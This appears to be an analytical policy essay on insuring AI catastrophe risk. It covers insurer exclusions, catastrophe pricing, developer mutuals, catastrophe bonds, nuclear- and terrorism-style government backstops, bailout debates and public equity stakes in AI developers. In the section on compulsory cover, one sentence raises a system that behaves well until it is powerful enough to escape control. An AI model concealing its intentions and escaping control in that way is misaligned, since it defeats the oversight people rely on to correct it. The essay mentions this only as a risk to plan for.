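Insurers already cover many AI harms without having priced them. If an AI agent gives a client bad advice, the developer's professional liability policy may pay because nobody thought to exclude AI. The industry calls this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers may be underestimating it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they are only weak evidence that insurers are underestimating the risk.

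Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI at about the same time. Mosaic, a specialty insurer, covers some software that contains AI but not large language models. Its head of European cyber insurance called them "too much of a black box," according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that businesses may adopt AI more slowly as a result.

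Exclusions for the largest disasters are much older. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the developer of the power-grid agent would probably not be covered for a blackout.

Start-ups including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are trying to fill the gap with policies written for AI, mostly for businesses that build or use AI products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes this cover as early and inconsistent, but forecasts that businesses will be able to buy billions of dollars of it by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

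Frontier developers want much more cover. In 2025 people familiar with OpenAI's insurance told the *Financial Times* that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while another source said the amount was much lower. In the same report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the correlation problem in the table above, saying that insurers could not afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from an AI provider's mistake.

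Insurers told Trout that they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. At 8 percent, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. If the chance of a full claim were 1 percent a year, the developer would pay eight times its expected loss. Trout expects hardly anyone to sell cover above about $500 million.

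Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the expertise or capacity to cover an AI catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers adds that Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for insuring directors and officers against lawsuits.

The figures support Anthropic's doubts about capacity. Trout estimates that any one company can insure at most about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of capital in 2023, and he roughly estimates that this backed $30 trillion to $45 trillion of coverage. Insurers can cover far more than they hold because losses such as house fires don't all happen in the same year. An AI disaster costing $300 billion would use up over a quarter of the capital that also backs insurance for American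 homes and cars.

Anthropic needs insurance against ordinary lawsuits less than it did in 2025. That year, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). That is more than six times the coverage the insurance market could plausibly offer it, although Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers far more than it has on hand.

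### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually price a risk from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks critics overstate this problem. Nuclear insurers also had very little data, yet by the 1970s they had estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Insurers can also learn a lot by attacking an AI model in tests, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction.

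Trout finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well if they have thought of them beforehand, but badly otherwise. Few had priced an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, but cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents in claims that year for each dollar of premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced such attacks successfully. But the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion of its NotPetya losses under property policies. Cyber insurers did well partly because claims for much of the loss went to other insurers, who had never priced the risk. The same could easily happen with AI through silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses because it doesn't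 exclude them.

Reactors also changed slowly, while the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. By the end of a one-year policy, a developer's agents might handle tasks eight times as long as those the insurer tested at the start. The insurer could reprice the policy whenever the developer released a new model, but the developer would then have little protection against sudden premium increases.

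Carpenter suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) that the American government should have insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would be cheap, and even crude estimates could show how much silent cover insurers have sold. Trout supports such exercises but expects insurers to respond by adding exclusions to their policies unless something else makes them offer cover.

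### Whether insurers make developers safer

Insurers can counter moral hazard by inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less and refusing the worst. They may also reduce risks in ways that no customer would alone. An insurer that covers a whole neighborhood gains when one house becomes fireproof, because the house next door is safer too. An insurer that covered several AI developers would likewise gain from safety research that all of them could use.

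Insurance has a mixed record of making other industries safer. One American study found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. Pollution insurance seems to have reduced rare, serious accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but it has sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example but probably closer to AI insurance. After an attack, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's potential payout but makes another attack more likely. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that cyber insurers also lacked good data, because companies did not have to report most attacks, and that AI insurers will face similar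 problems.

In Trout's account, insurers work harder to prevent harm when they have a few large customers than when they have many small ones. Insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Insurers also do more when a single claim could threaten their survival, because they can't wait to learn the right price from accidents. Clear and strict liability helps too, because insurers then gain less from hiring lawyers and more from preventing harm.

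### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement based on these findings. It would apply only to frontier developers and cover only named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Policies couldn't exclude infrastructure failures or biological, chemical or nuclear harm, and the insurer would need a high credit rating.

The developer also couldn't use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already have captives, but a captive is a form of self-insurance and has no independent reason to challenge its parent's decisions.

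Trout expects little from a broader rule requiring thousands of companies to buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would compete to sell small policies, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims data to work out the right price.

Frontier developers could afford the cover Trout would require. At premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But insurers might refuse to sell such a policy at any price. If developers couldn't buy the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier development, so Trout pairs it with ways to create a new insurer.

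The plan's biggest weakness is that the insurer would have little at stake. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Halving that chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only $10 million to an insurer whose payout was capped at $2 billion. The insurer would gain no more from halving the chance of a $100 trillion disaster. Capping an insurer's losses weakens its incentive to prevent a catastrophe, just as limited liability does for shareholders.

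Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction. He hopes that precautions against smaller disasters will also make the largest ones less likely, much as Weil hopes that punitive damages for small accidents will. This is plausible for some safeguards, such as controls on what an agent can access, but less so if the danger comes from a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control. An independent insurer could be useful even with little money at stake, because it would have the right to inspect developers and less reason than they do to be optimistic.

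### A mutual insurer owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. It returns any surplus to them, so cover usually costs less than it would from an insurer with outside shareholders. In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Kvist proposed a mutual for frontier AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. All three work for AIUC, which could gain from a larger AI insurance market. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research.

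The model is nuclear power, where American plant operators insure some of their risks through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Trout also argues that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members, which would help with the lack of expertise that worries Anthropic. Members would have a financial reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

The proposal's main weakness is that a handful of developers can't pool much risk. With five equal members and independent losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is still 45 percent of a single member's. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, it is 77 percent. An attack that worked against all five members' models could produce five claims on the same day, and the companies making those claims would also be the ones paying them. Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for catastrophes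 and supports a mutual mainly as a way to supervise developers.

The mutual's independence therefore matters, but it is also doubtful. Under a negligence rule, a mutual that insured the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping common standards low. Strict liability would remove this incentive. The mutual also couldn't freely use its strongest threat, expulsion, because American antitrust law gives insurers broad exemptions but doesn't allow them to organize a boycott. An expelled developer could argue that its rivals were shutting it out of the market.

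If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association. Private insurers jointly cover other nuclear risks through American Nuclear Insurers, which has its own engineers and inspects plants. Trout expects an association to cost developers more and produce less safety research than a mutual, but it would keep competitors from writing each other's safety rules.

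### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. If a developer arranged a $1 billion bond, a separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The investors would get their money back with interest unless a catastrophe happened before the bond expired, in which case the money would go toward the damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already used such bonds for earthquake risk.

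Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money at the start, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Investors can also charge little for bearing earthquake risk, because earthquakes have little to do with the stock market and each investor can hold a small share. If a $1 billion bond has a 1 percent chance of total loss each year, investors who wanted compensation only for their expected loss would accept $10 million a year on top of the safe interest rate.

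An AI catastrophe might also hit the stock market. If it halved investors' wealth, and their relative risk aversion were 2, each dollar lost on the bond would hurt about four times as much as usual, so they would want about $40 million a year. Spreading this systematic risk among taxpayers can't remove it either.

An AI catastrophe may be harder to define than to price. An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude, but AI damage has no such scale. If hackers used several companies' models to shut down a power grid, investors and victims could argue for years about whether a model had caused the damage, and whose it was. A bond that paid whenever a blackout exceeded a certain size would avoid the argument, but it would also pay for blackouts caused by storms.

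### Where each harm falls

| AI harm | Private insurance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors in different products | Insurable | There are many small, separate losses |
| Lawsuits against a frontier developer | Insurable with limits | There are few developers, and one claim can exceed $1 billion |
| One flaw in a model that thousands of firms use | Insurable with limits | Claims arrive together, so insurers must cap or exclude them |
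| An AI-caused blackout or major cyberattack | Insurable with limits | Cover might reach $20 billion, but most policies now exclude infrastructure failure |
| A release that endangers everyone | Uninsurable | The loss could exceed the whole industry's capital |
| Human extinction | Uninsurable | Nobody would be left to pay or to claim |
| Gradual loss of jobs to AI | Uninsurable | No single accident causes it, and many workers would claim at once |
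| Investors' losses in an AI slump | Uninsurable | The losses are systematic, and investors bear them in return for possible gains |

An insurer could sell a $2 billion policy against a release that endangers everyone. The policy would be somewhat useful for supervising the developer, but it would cover almost none of people's losses. Investors who fear a slump can sell their shares or pay someone else to take the risk, but another investor still bears it.

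The choice of limit matters most for the harms marked "insurable with limits". If insurers capped their total payments for a shared flaw at $1 billion and the flaw cost all 10,000 firms $1 million each, every firm would recover a tenth of its loss. The firms would bear the other $9 billion unless they could recover it from the developer or the state paid.

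## The state as last insurer and as part-owner

In the earlier example, a flaw in a widely used model left firms with $9 billion of uninsured losses. Covering them would cost 250 million taxpayers $36 each. The state can promise to cover such losses without holding capital in advance, because it can tax people afterward. An insurer can also raise its prices after a bad year, but its customers can leave.

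A state can also borrow to spread a loss over time. Suppose an AI disaster costs the government $3 trillion, or $12,000 per taxpayer. If a household on $50,000 paid $12,000 in one year, it would suffer as much as if it had lost about $15,800 in small amounts. If the government instead borrowed the money at 2 percent above inflation and repaid it over 30 years, the household would pay $536 a year, and the burden would be equivalent to about $12,100 today. Some of the people repaying the debt would have been born after the disaster.

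The American government already acts as a last insurer for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and most proposals for AI borrow from one of these schemes.

### Nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes three layers of cover today: insurers pay about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, reactor operators jointly pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop.

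The operators pay their layer only after an accident. With about 95 reactors in the country, a $10 billion accident at any one of them would cost the operators $100 million per reactor. They therefore have good reason to watch each other, which they do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator warnings that the utility had not acted on.

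For many years the government sold reactor operators an indemnity, a promise to pay claims of up to $500 million above their private cover. The fee was $30 a year per megawatt of heat output, so a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000. That covered the government's expected cost only if the chance of a full payout was below about 1 in 5,600 a year. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a fee based on output also gave operators no reward for running a plant more safely. The operators' joint layer has since replaced these indemnities for large reactors. Operators now owe nothing above that layer, and Congress has promised only to consider how to compensate victims for the rest.

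The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. The government has never paid a claim for an accident at a commercial reactor, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the scheme has earned it a modest profit.

The scheme can still be a subsidy. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $200 billion. The expected loss above the operators' limit is then about $177 million a year across the industry. Operators pay nothing to cover that loss, so either victims or taxpayers bear the risk.

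### Terrorist attacks

When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 11, 2001 attacks, borrowers could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans. This grounded commercial flights and halted major construction projects.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which makes insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance in the program. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining claims, up to a national limit of $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay $400 million and the government $800 million.

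The government charges nothing upfront for this coverage. Carpenter explains that the Treasury must instead recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums if total losses stay below a threshold set by law. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that changing this threshold would affect the government's exposure more than changing insurers' deductibles or shares of losses. The program paid no claims in its first two decades because the Treasury never certified an attack as an act of terrorism. Congress has renewed it four times, and it expires at the end of 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*.

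People disagree about whether the terrorism program is a subsidy. A 2025 memo by the think tank FDD, which proposes a similar program for cyberattacks, says that well-designed surcharges could reduce the cost to taxpayers to almost nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Both claims can be true. Surcharges could repay taxpayers, but the owner of a warehouse in Nebraska would have to pay them too, not just the owner of a Manhattan skyscraper, so the skyscraper's owner would still get cheap protection and little reward for making the building safer.

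| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Charge before an event | Once a small fee based on plant size | None |
| Who pays first | Insurers, then reactor operators jointly | Insurers |
| Federal claims paid | None for commercial reactors | None in the first two decades |
| Form of the subsidy | A limit on what operators owe | Free cover for insurers |

### Trout's compulsory indemnity

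Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Developers therefore already have a kind of free insurance, and in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* he proposes making them pay for it. Any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to buy a government indemnity for each training run.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 15 percent of the group to say that a training run has more than a 1 percent chance of causing disaster, and 30 percent say so, the people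 who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so that each expects to score best by answering honestly.

Developers could lower their fees by understating the risks. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own risk estimate when setting its fee, so it would gain little from lying unless it colluded with its rivals. He would fine collusion heavily.

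But the survey only rewards experts for answering sincerely, and they can all still be wrong. For a $1 trillion disaster, an estimated probability of 0.01 percent implies a fee of $100 million, while an estimate of 1 percent implies $10 billion. Terrorism insurers also have difficulty estimating probabilities, though they have some past attacks to use as data.

The effect on moral hazard depends on how the government sets the fee. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If the fee depended on nothing else, his scheme would repeat the mistake he finds in the nuclear one, because a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by making the same model safer. He also mentions individual fees, which would work better if the survey asked about each company's safeguards. Suppose a developer owes a $1 billion fee and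 could halve its risk by spending $300 million on safeguards. It would buy them if that halved its fee, and would probably skip them otherwise.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more supporters. Under the formula Trout favors, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If one developer gives $100 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, for a total of $400 million. This would favor research that helps the whole industry, which developers otherwise have little reason to fund.

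In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout also suggests capping developers' liability for catastrophes. He argues that this need not cause moral hazard, because a company can't pay more than it has, and he doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. His argument was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because a $200 billion cap would protect most of Anthropic's market value if the company caused a disaster.

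### Allen's staged backstop

Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism one. His September 2026 paper adopts a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, in which private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so and an industry pool would pay the next few tens of billions. The federal government would pay only for losses above that, so that insurers and developers would still have money at stake.

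Allen would introduce the backstop in stages. The government would start by collecting reports of AI incidents, including compulsory reports of the most severe ones, and by identifying which losses businesses can't insure. Without that information, he warns, Congress would be authorizing the backstop "in the dark." The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe and specify who certifies that one has occurred. He points to Merck's dispute with its insurers, which lasted until 2024, over whether the NotPetya attack was an act of war.

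Allen also wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI systems, which could help control moral hazard. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed that idea, sponsored his study.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about AI's insurability will turn out to be exaggerated. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a guarantee costs taxpayers something as soon as they start bearing the risk, even if it never pays out, and it may make developers less careful.

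The industry pool could also be much larger. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool would owe $4 billion each, about 3 percent of what Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. If each were liable for up to $50 billion, the five would cover up to $250 billion before taxpayers paid anything. But that money might be hard to collect after a disaster. Most reactors can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, whereas an AI catastrophe might reduce every developer's revenue at once, so developers should probably pay part of their share in advance.

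### Carpenter's hypothetical disasters

Carpenter proposes having insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, which would not commit the government to paying for them. The proposal copies the terrorism program's yearly data call, in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

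Insurers above a certain size have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent of them respond. More than 700 took part that year, according to estimates that Carpenter cites, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. The whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

This would create no moral hazard, because nobody would receive any new protection. But it would supply only one of the two numbers needed to set a price, because insurers estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. In one past scenario, an attack on nuclear plants cost more than $240 billion. If an AI disaster cost that much, a fair yearly charge for covering it would be $24 million at an annual probability of 0.01 percent and $2.4 billion at 1 percent. Trout's survey could supply the probability.

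More than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, according to Allen. If the exercise counted only insured losses, its estimates would fall as exclusions spread, even though the danger hadn't changed, so the Treasury should ask for estimates of uninsured losses too. Carpenter acknowledges that an AI disaster could be global and set off further disasters, which would be much harder to estimate than a single attack.

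### When a disaster shrinks the tax base

A government's ability to pay depends on taxpayers' incomes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. Federal taxes take about 17 percent of output, so if output fell by a total of $3 trillion, the government would lose about $510 billion of revenue, about five times the direct damage.

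Most of this revenue would be lost whether or not the government had promised to pay for the damage. A backstop might reduce the loss if it kept insurance available and prevented a freeze like the one after September 11. For a disaster of this size, a rich country that could still borrow would probably be better off with a backstop.

The case for the state as last insurer weakens as the disaster grows. If the government had to collect $1,200 from each taxpayer after incomes halved to $25,000, the payment would hurt about as much as losing $5,000 in normal times. Lenders might also doubt that the economy would recover enough to repay them. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't cover the damages from an existential catastrophe either. Fees that developers pay beforehand could still discourage dangerous training runs, but the indemnity would be worthless.

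| Proposal | Effect on developers' care | Source of the price | If the disaster ruins the tax base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's indemnity | Good if fees reflect safeguards | Surveyed experts | Fees still deter, but the state can't pay |
| Allen's backstop | Good up to the limit of the private layers | Incident data, once it exists | Only money collected beforehand is safe |
| Carpenter's exercise | Little direct effect | Insurers estimate costs but not probabilities | Scenarios could show the problem, but nobody is covered |

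### The dispute over OpenAI's financing

These proposals concern third-party risk, but the state may also end up bearing financial risk. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" might help the company finance its data centers. Friar soon withdrew the word, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

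Critics were not reassured. The People United's campaign page *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* still cites Friar's remark and a letter in which OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout because other developers would replace any that failed. This is a good reason not to rescue a single company while its rivals are healthy, but it doesn't apply if demand for AI collapses and several fail together. The campaign page also quotes the president's "AI czar" saying the country "can't afford to go backwards," which investors might take as a hint that the government would step in.

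### Rescues that lenders expect

Hints of government support can matter even if the government never pays. In the earlier example of an AI company's $10 billion loan, lenders expected to lose $300 million. If they thought there was an even chance that the government would cover any shortfall, they would expect to lose only $150 million. They could then charge the company less interest, giving it a subsidy that no legislature had approved.

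*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue. The government would rescue AI companies after a catastrophe only if the disaster were large enough to force an emergency response and it thought the economy or national security couldn't do without the industry. The rescue could also come as cheap loans or generous contracts. The hazard would be smaller if people expected a disaster to turn the government against AI companies.

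Some public support might arrive without any decision to rescue AI companies. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, describes one route, through life insurance. Private credit companies own many AI-related assets, and their parent companies often own life insurers, which can end up holding the bad loans. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders with money raised from the surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct part of what they pay from their taxes. Taxpayers could therefore help pay for an AI slump without any vote on a bailout. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe another route, a bill they say is full of giveaways to the AI sector. Such help lowers an industry's costs in good years as well as bad, so "subsidy" seems a better word for it than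 "bailout."

Several groups already want politicians to rule out rescuing AI companies. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist requests for a bailout, and the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution against bailing out AI companies or financial institutions that become insolvent by investing in them.

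Under the resolution described in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026), failing companies would reorganize or sell their assets in bankruptcy, while the government would help households directly and protect retirement savings. Public money would go to people who had not chosen the risk. A bankrupt company's data centers could keep running under new owners, and its shareholders and lenders would bear the losses they had agreed to bear.

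But the resolution is nonbinding, and a future Congress could ignore it in a crisis. If many banks and insurers were failing at once, letting them go bankrupt might hurt the same households the resolution is meant to protect. Casar and Waters also want AI companies and their lenders to disclose more about their debts. Disclosure might do more to prevent a rescue than the promise would, because regulators could act before the losses threatened the financial system.

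### Taking the losses without the gains

Arrow and Lind assumed that a government takes all of a project's returns, but a guarantee gives it only the losses. If the returns of the $10 billion AI project, with its standard deviation of $100 billion, follow a bell curve, its average gain is $45.1 billion when years of loss count as zero, and its average loss is $35.1 billion when years of gain count as zero. The difference is the project's expected gain of $10 billion.

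| Arrangement | Taxpayers' expected result | Private owners' expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns the whole project | +$10 billion | $0 |
| The government covers all losses | −$35.1 billion | +$45.1 billion |
| The government covers all losses and gets 5% of gains | −$32.8 billion | +$42.8 billion |
| The government covers all losses and gets 78% of gains | About $0 | About $10 billion |
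| The government owns 5% and guarantees nothing | +$0.5 billion | +$9.5 billion |

Spreading risk across taxpayers still reduces its cost when the government covers the losses. With 250 million taxpayers and independent returns, the total cost of risk is only about $0.2 billion. But each taxpayer now expects to lose $140 instead of gaining $40, and spreading the loss among more people would still leave each of them with an expected loss.

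A guarantee also changes which projects the owners prefer. Suppose they could choose a worse project, with an expected loss of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $200 billion. With their losses covered, they would expect to gain $74.9 billion from it, so they would choose it over the better one. Taxpayers would expect to lose $84.9 billion.

The government already shares in private gains through taxes. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21 percent, which would bring in at most $9.5 billion from the original project. This is more than a 5 percent stake would earn, but not nearly enough to pay for a full guarantee.

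### Shares, wealth funds and windfall clauses

In 2026, American politicians became interested in the government owning part of the AI industry. In June, President Trump told reporters that a partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026).

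By July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give the government 5 percent of their shares, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). At its value on the first day of trading, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth about $87.5 billion, or $350 per taxpayer.

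If the Treasury held such shares directly, it would share in ordinary profits and losses and could use its votes to influence the company. A donated stake costs taxpayers nothing at first, so the most they can lose is the value of the gift. For that stake, the government would be in roughly the position Arrow and Lind describe, although the returns would still move with the wider economy.

A public wealth fund would hold the shares separately from the government's budget. It could pay everyone an equal dividend, as Alaska does with income from its oil fund. The dividend would help workers if AI raised profits and lowered wages. A fund that held only AI shares would be worth least just when victims of an AI disaster needed its money. The fund could avoid this by gradually selling AI shares and buying other assets. Norway's fund invests the country's oil income abroad for a similar reason.

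A windfall clause is a company's pledge to share its profits if they become extremely large. Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed it in 2020. Suppose a developer promises 20 percent of yearly profits above 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. On profits of $100 billion, it would owe nothing under the pledge, while the portion belonging to a shareholder with 5 percent of the company would be $5 billion. On profits of $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion, and the shareholder's portion would be $75 billion.

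The pledge is easier to sign for a company that doubts it will ever earn so much, because the expected cost is low. The money could also go to people in other countries, who might have borne some of the risk. But a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to break its promise or move the profits elsewhere. A shareholder has a firmer legal claim and can benefit before profits reach that scale.

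None of these arrangements would make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. A government that accepted a 5 percent stake in place of strict liability would give up a claim for the full damage in exchange for a small share of the profits.

### An owner that writes the rules

A government that owns part of a developer may regulate it too gently. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict. Suppose a safety rule would reduce a developer's value by $50 billion and prevent $60 billion of expected harm to outsiders. The rule is worth adopting, but it would reduce the value of a 5 percent public stake by $2.5 billion, or of a 50 percent stake by $25 billion. The public accounts would show that loss but not the harm prevented.

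The profits tax already gives the government a similar reason to go easy on successful companies, so a 5 percent stake would add to an existing conflict of interest. But a public owner might be stricter than a private one, because citizens would suffer from an accident as well as profit from the company, and the government could use its shareholder votes to demand better safeguards.

The history of nuclear power is a reason to doubt that this would happen reliably. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought the agency put promotion ahead of safety. An independent fund with nonvoting shares would separate the two roles more, but give up the influence that might make a public owner useful.

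Public ownership could also lead to favoritism, since a government with shares in OpenAI and none in Anthropic would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI's models. Altman's idea of equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce this problem, though the government would then gain from protecting them against new competitors. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told *TIME* in October 2026 that the United States might take stakes in the two companies, and that he threatened penalties for rogue AI agents in the same interview. If the government held those stakes, a penalty large enough to deter either company would also reduce the value of the public's shares.

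Companies might welcome a public shareholder as insurance. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A stake could also make lenders more confident of a rescue, because a government that let the company fail would lose the value of its own shares. If that confidence lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of a developer's debt by one percentage point, the developer would save $1 billion a year, and taxpayers would bear more of its risk without having agreed to guarantee the debt.
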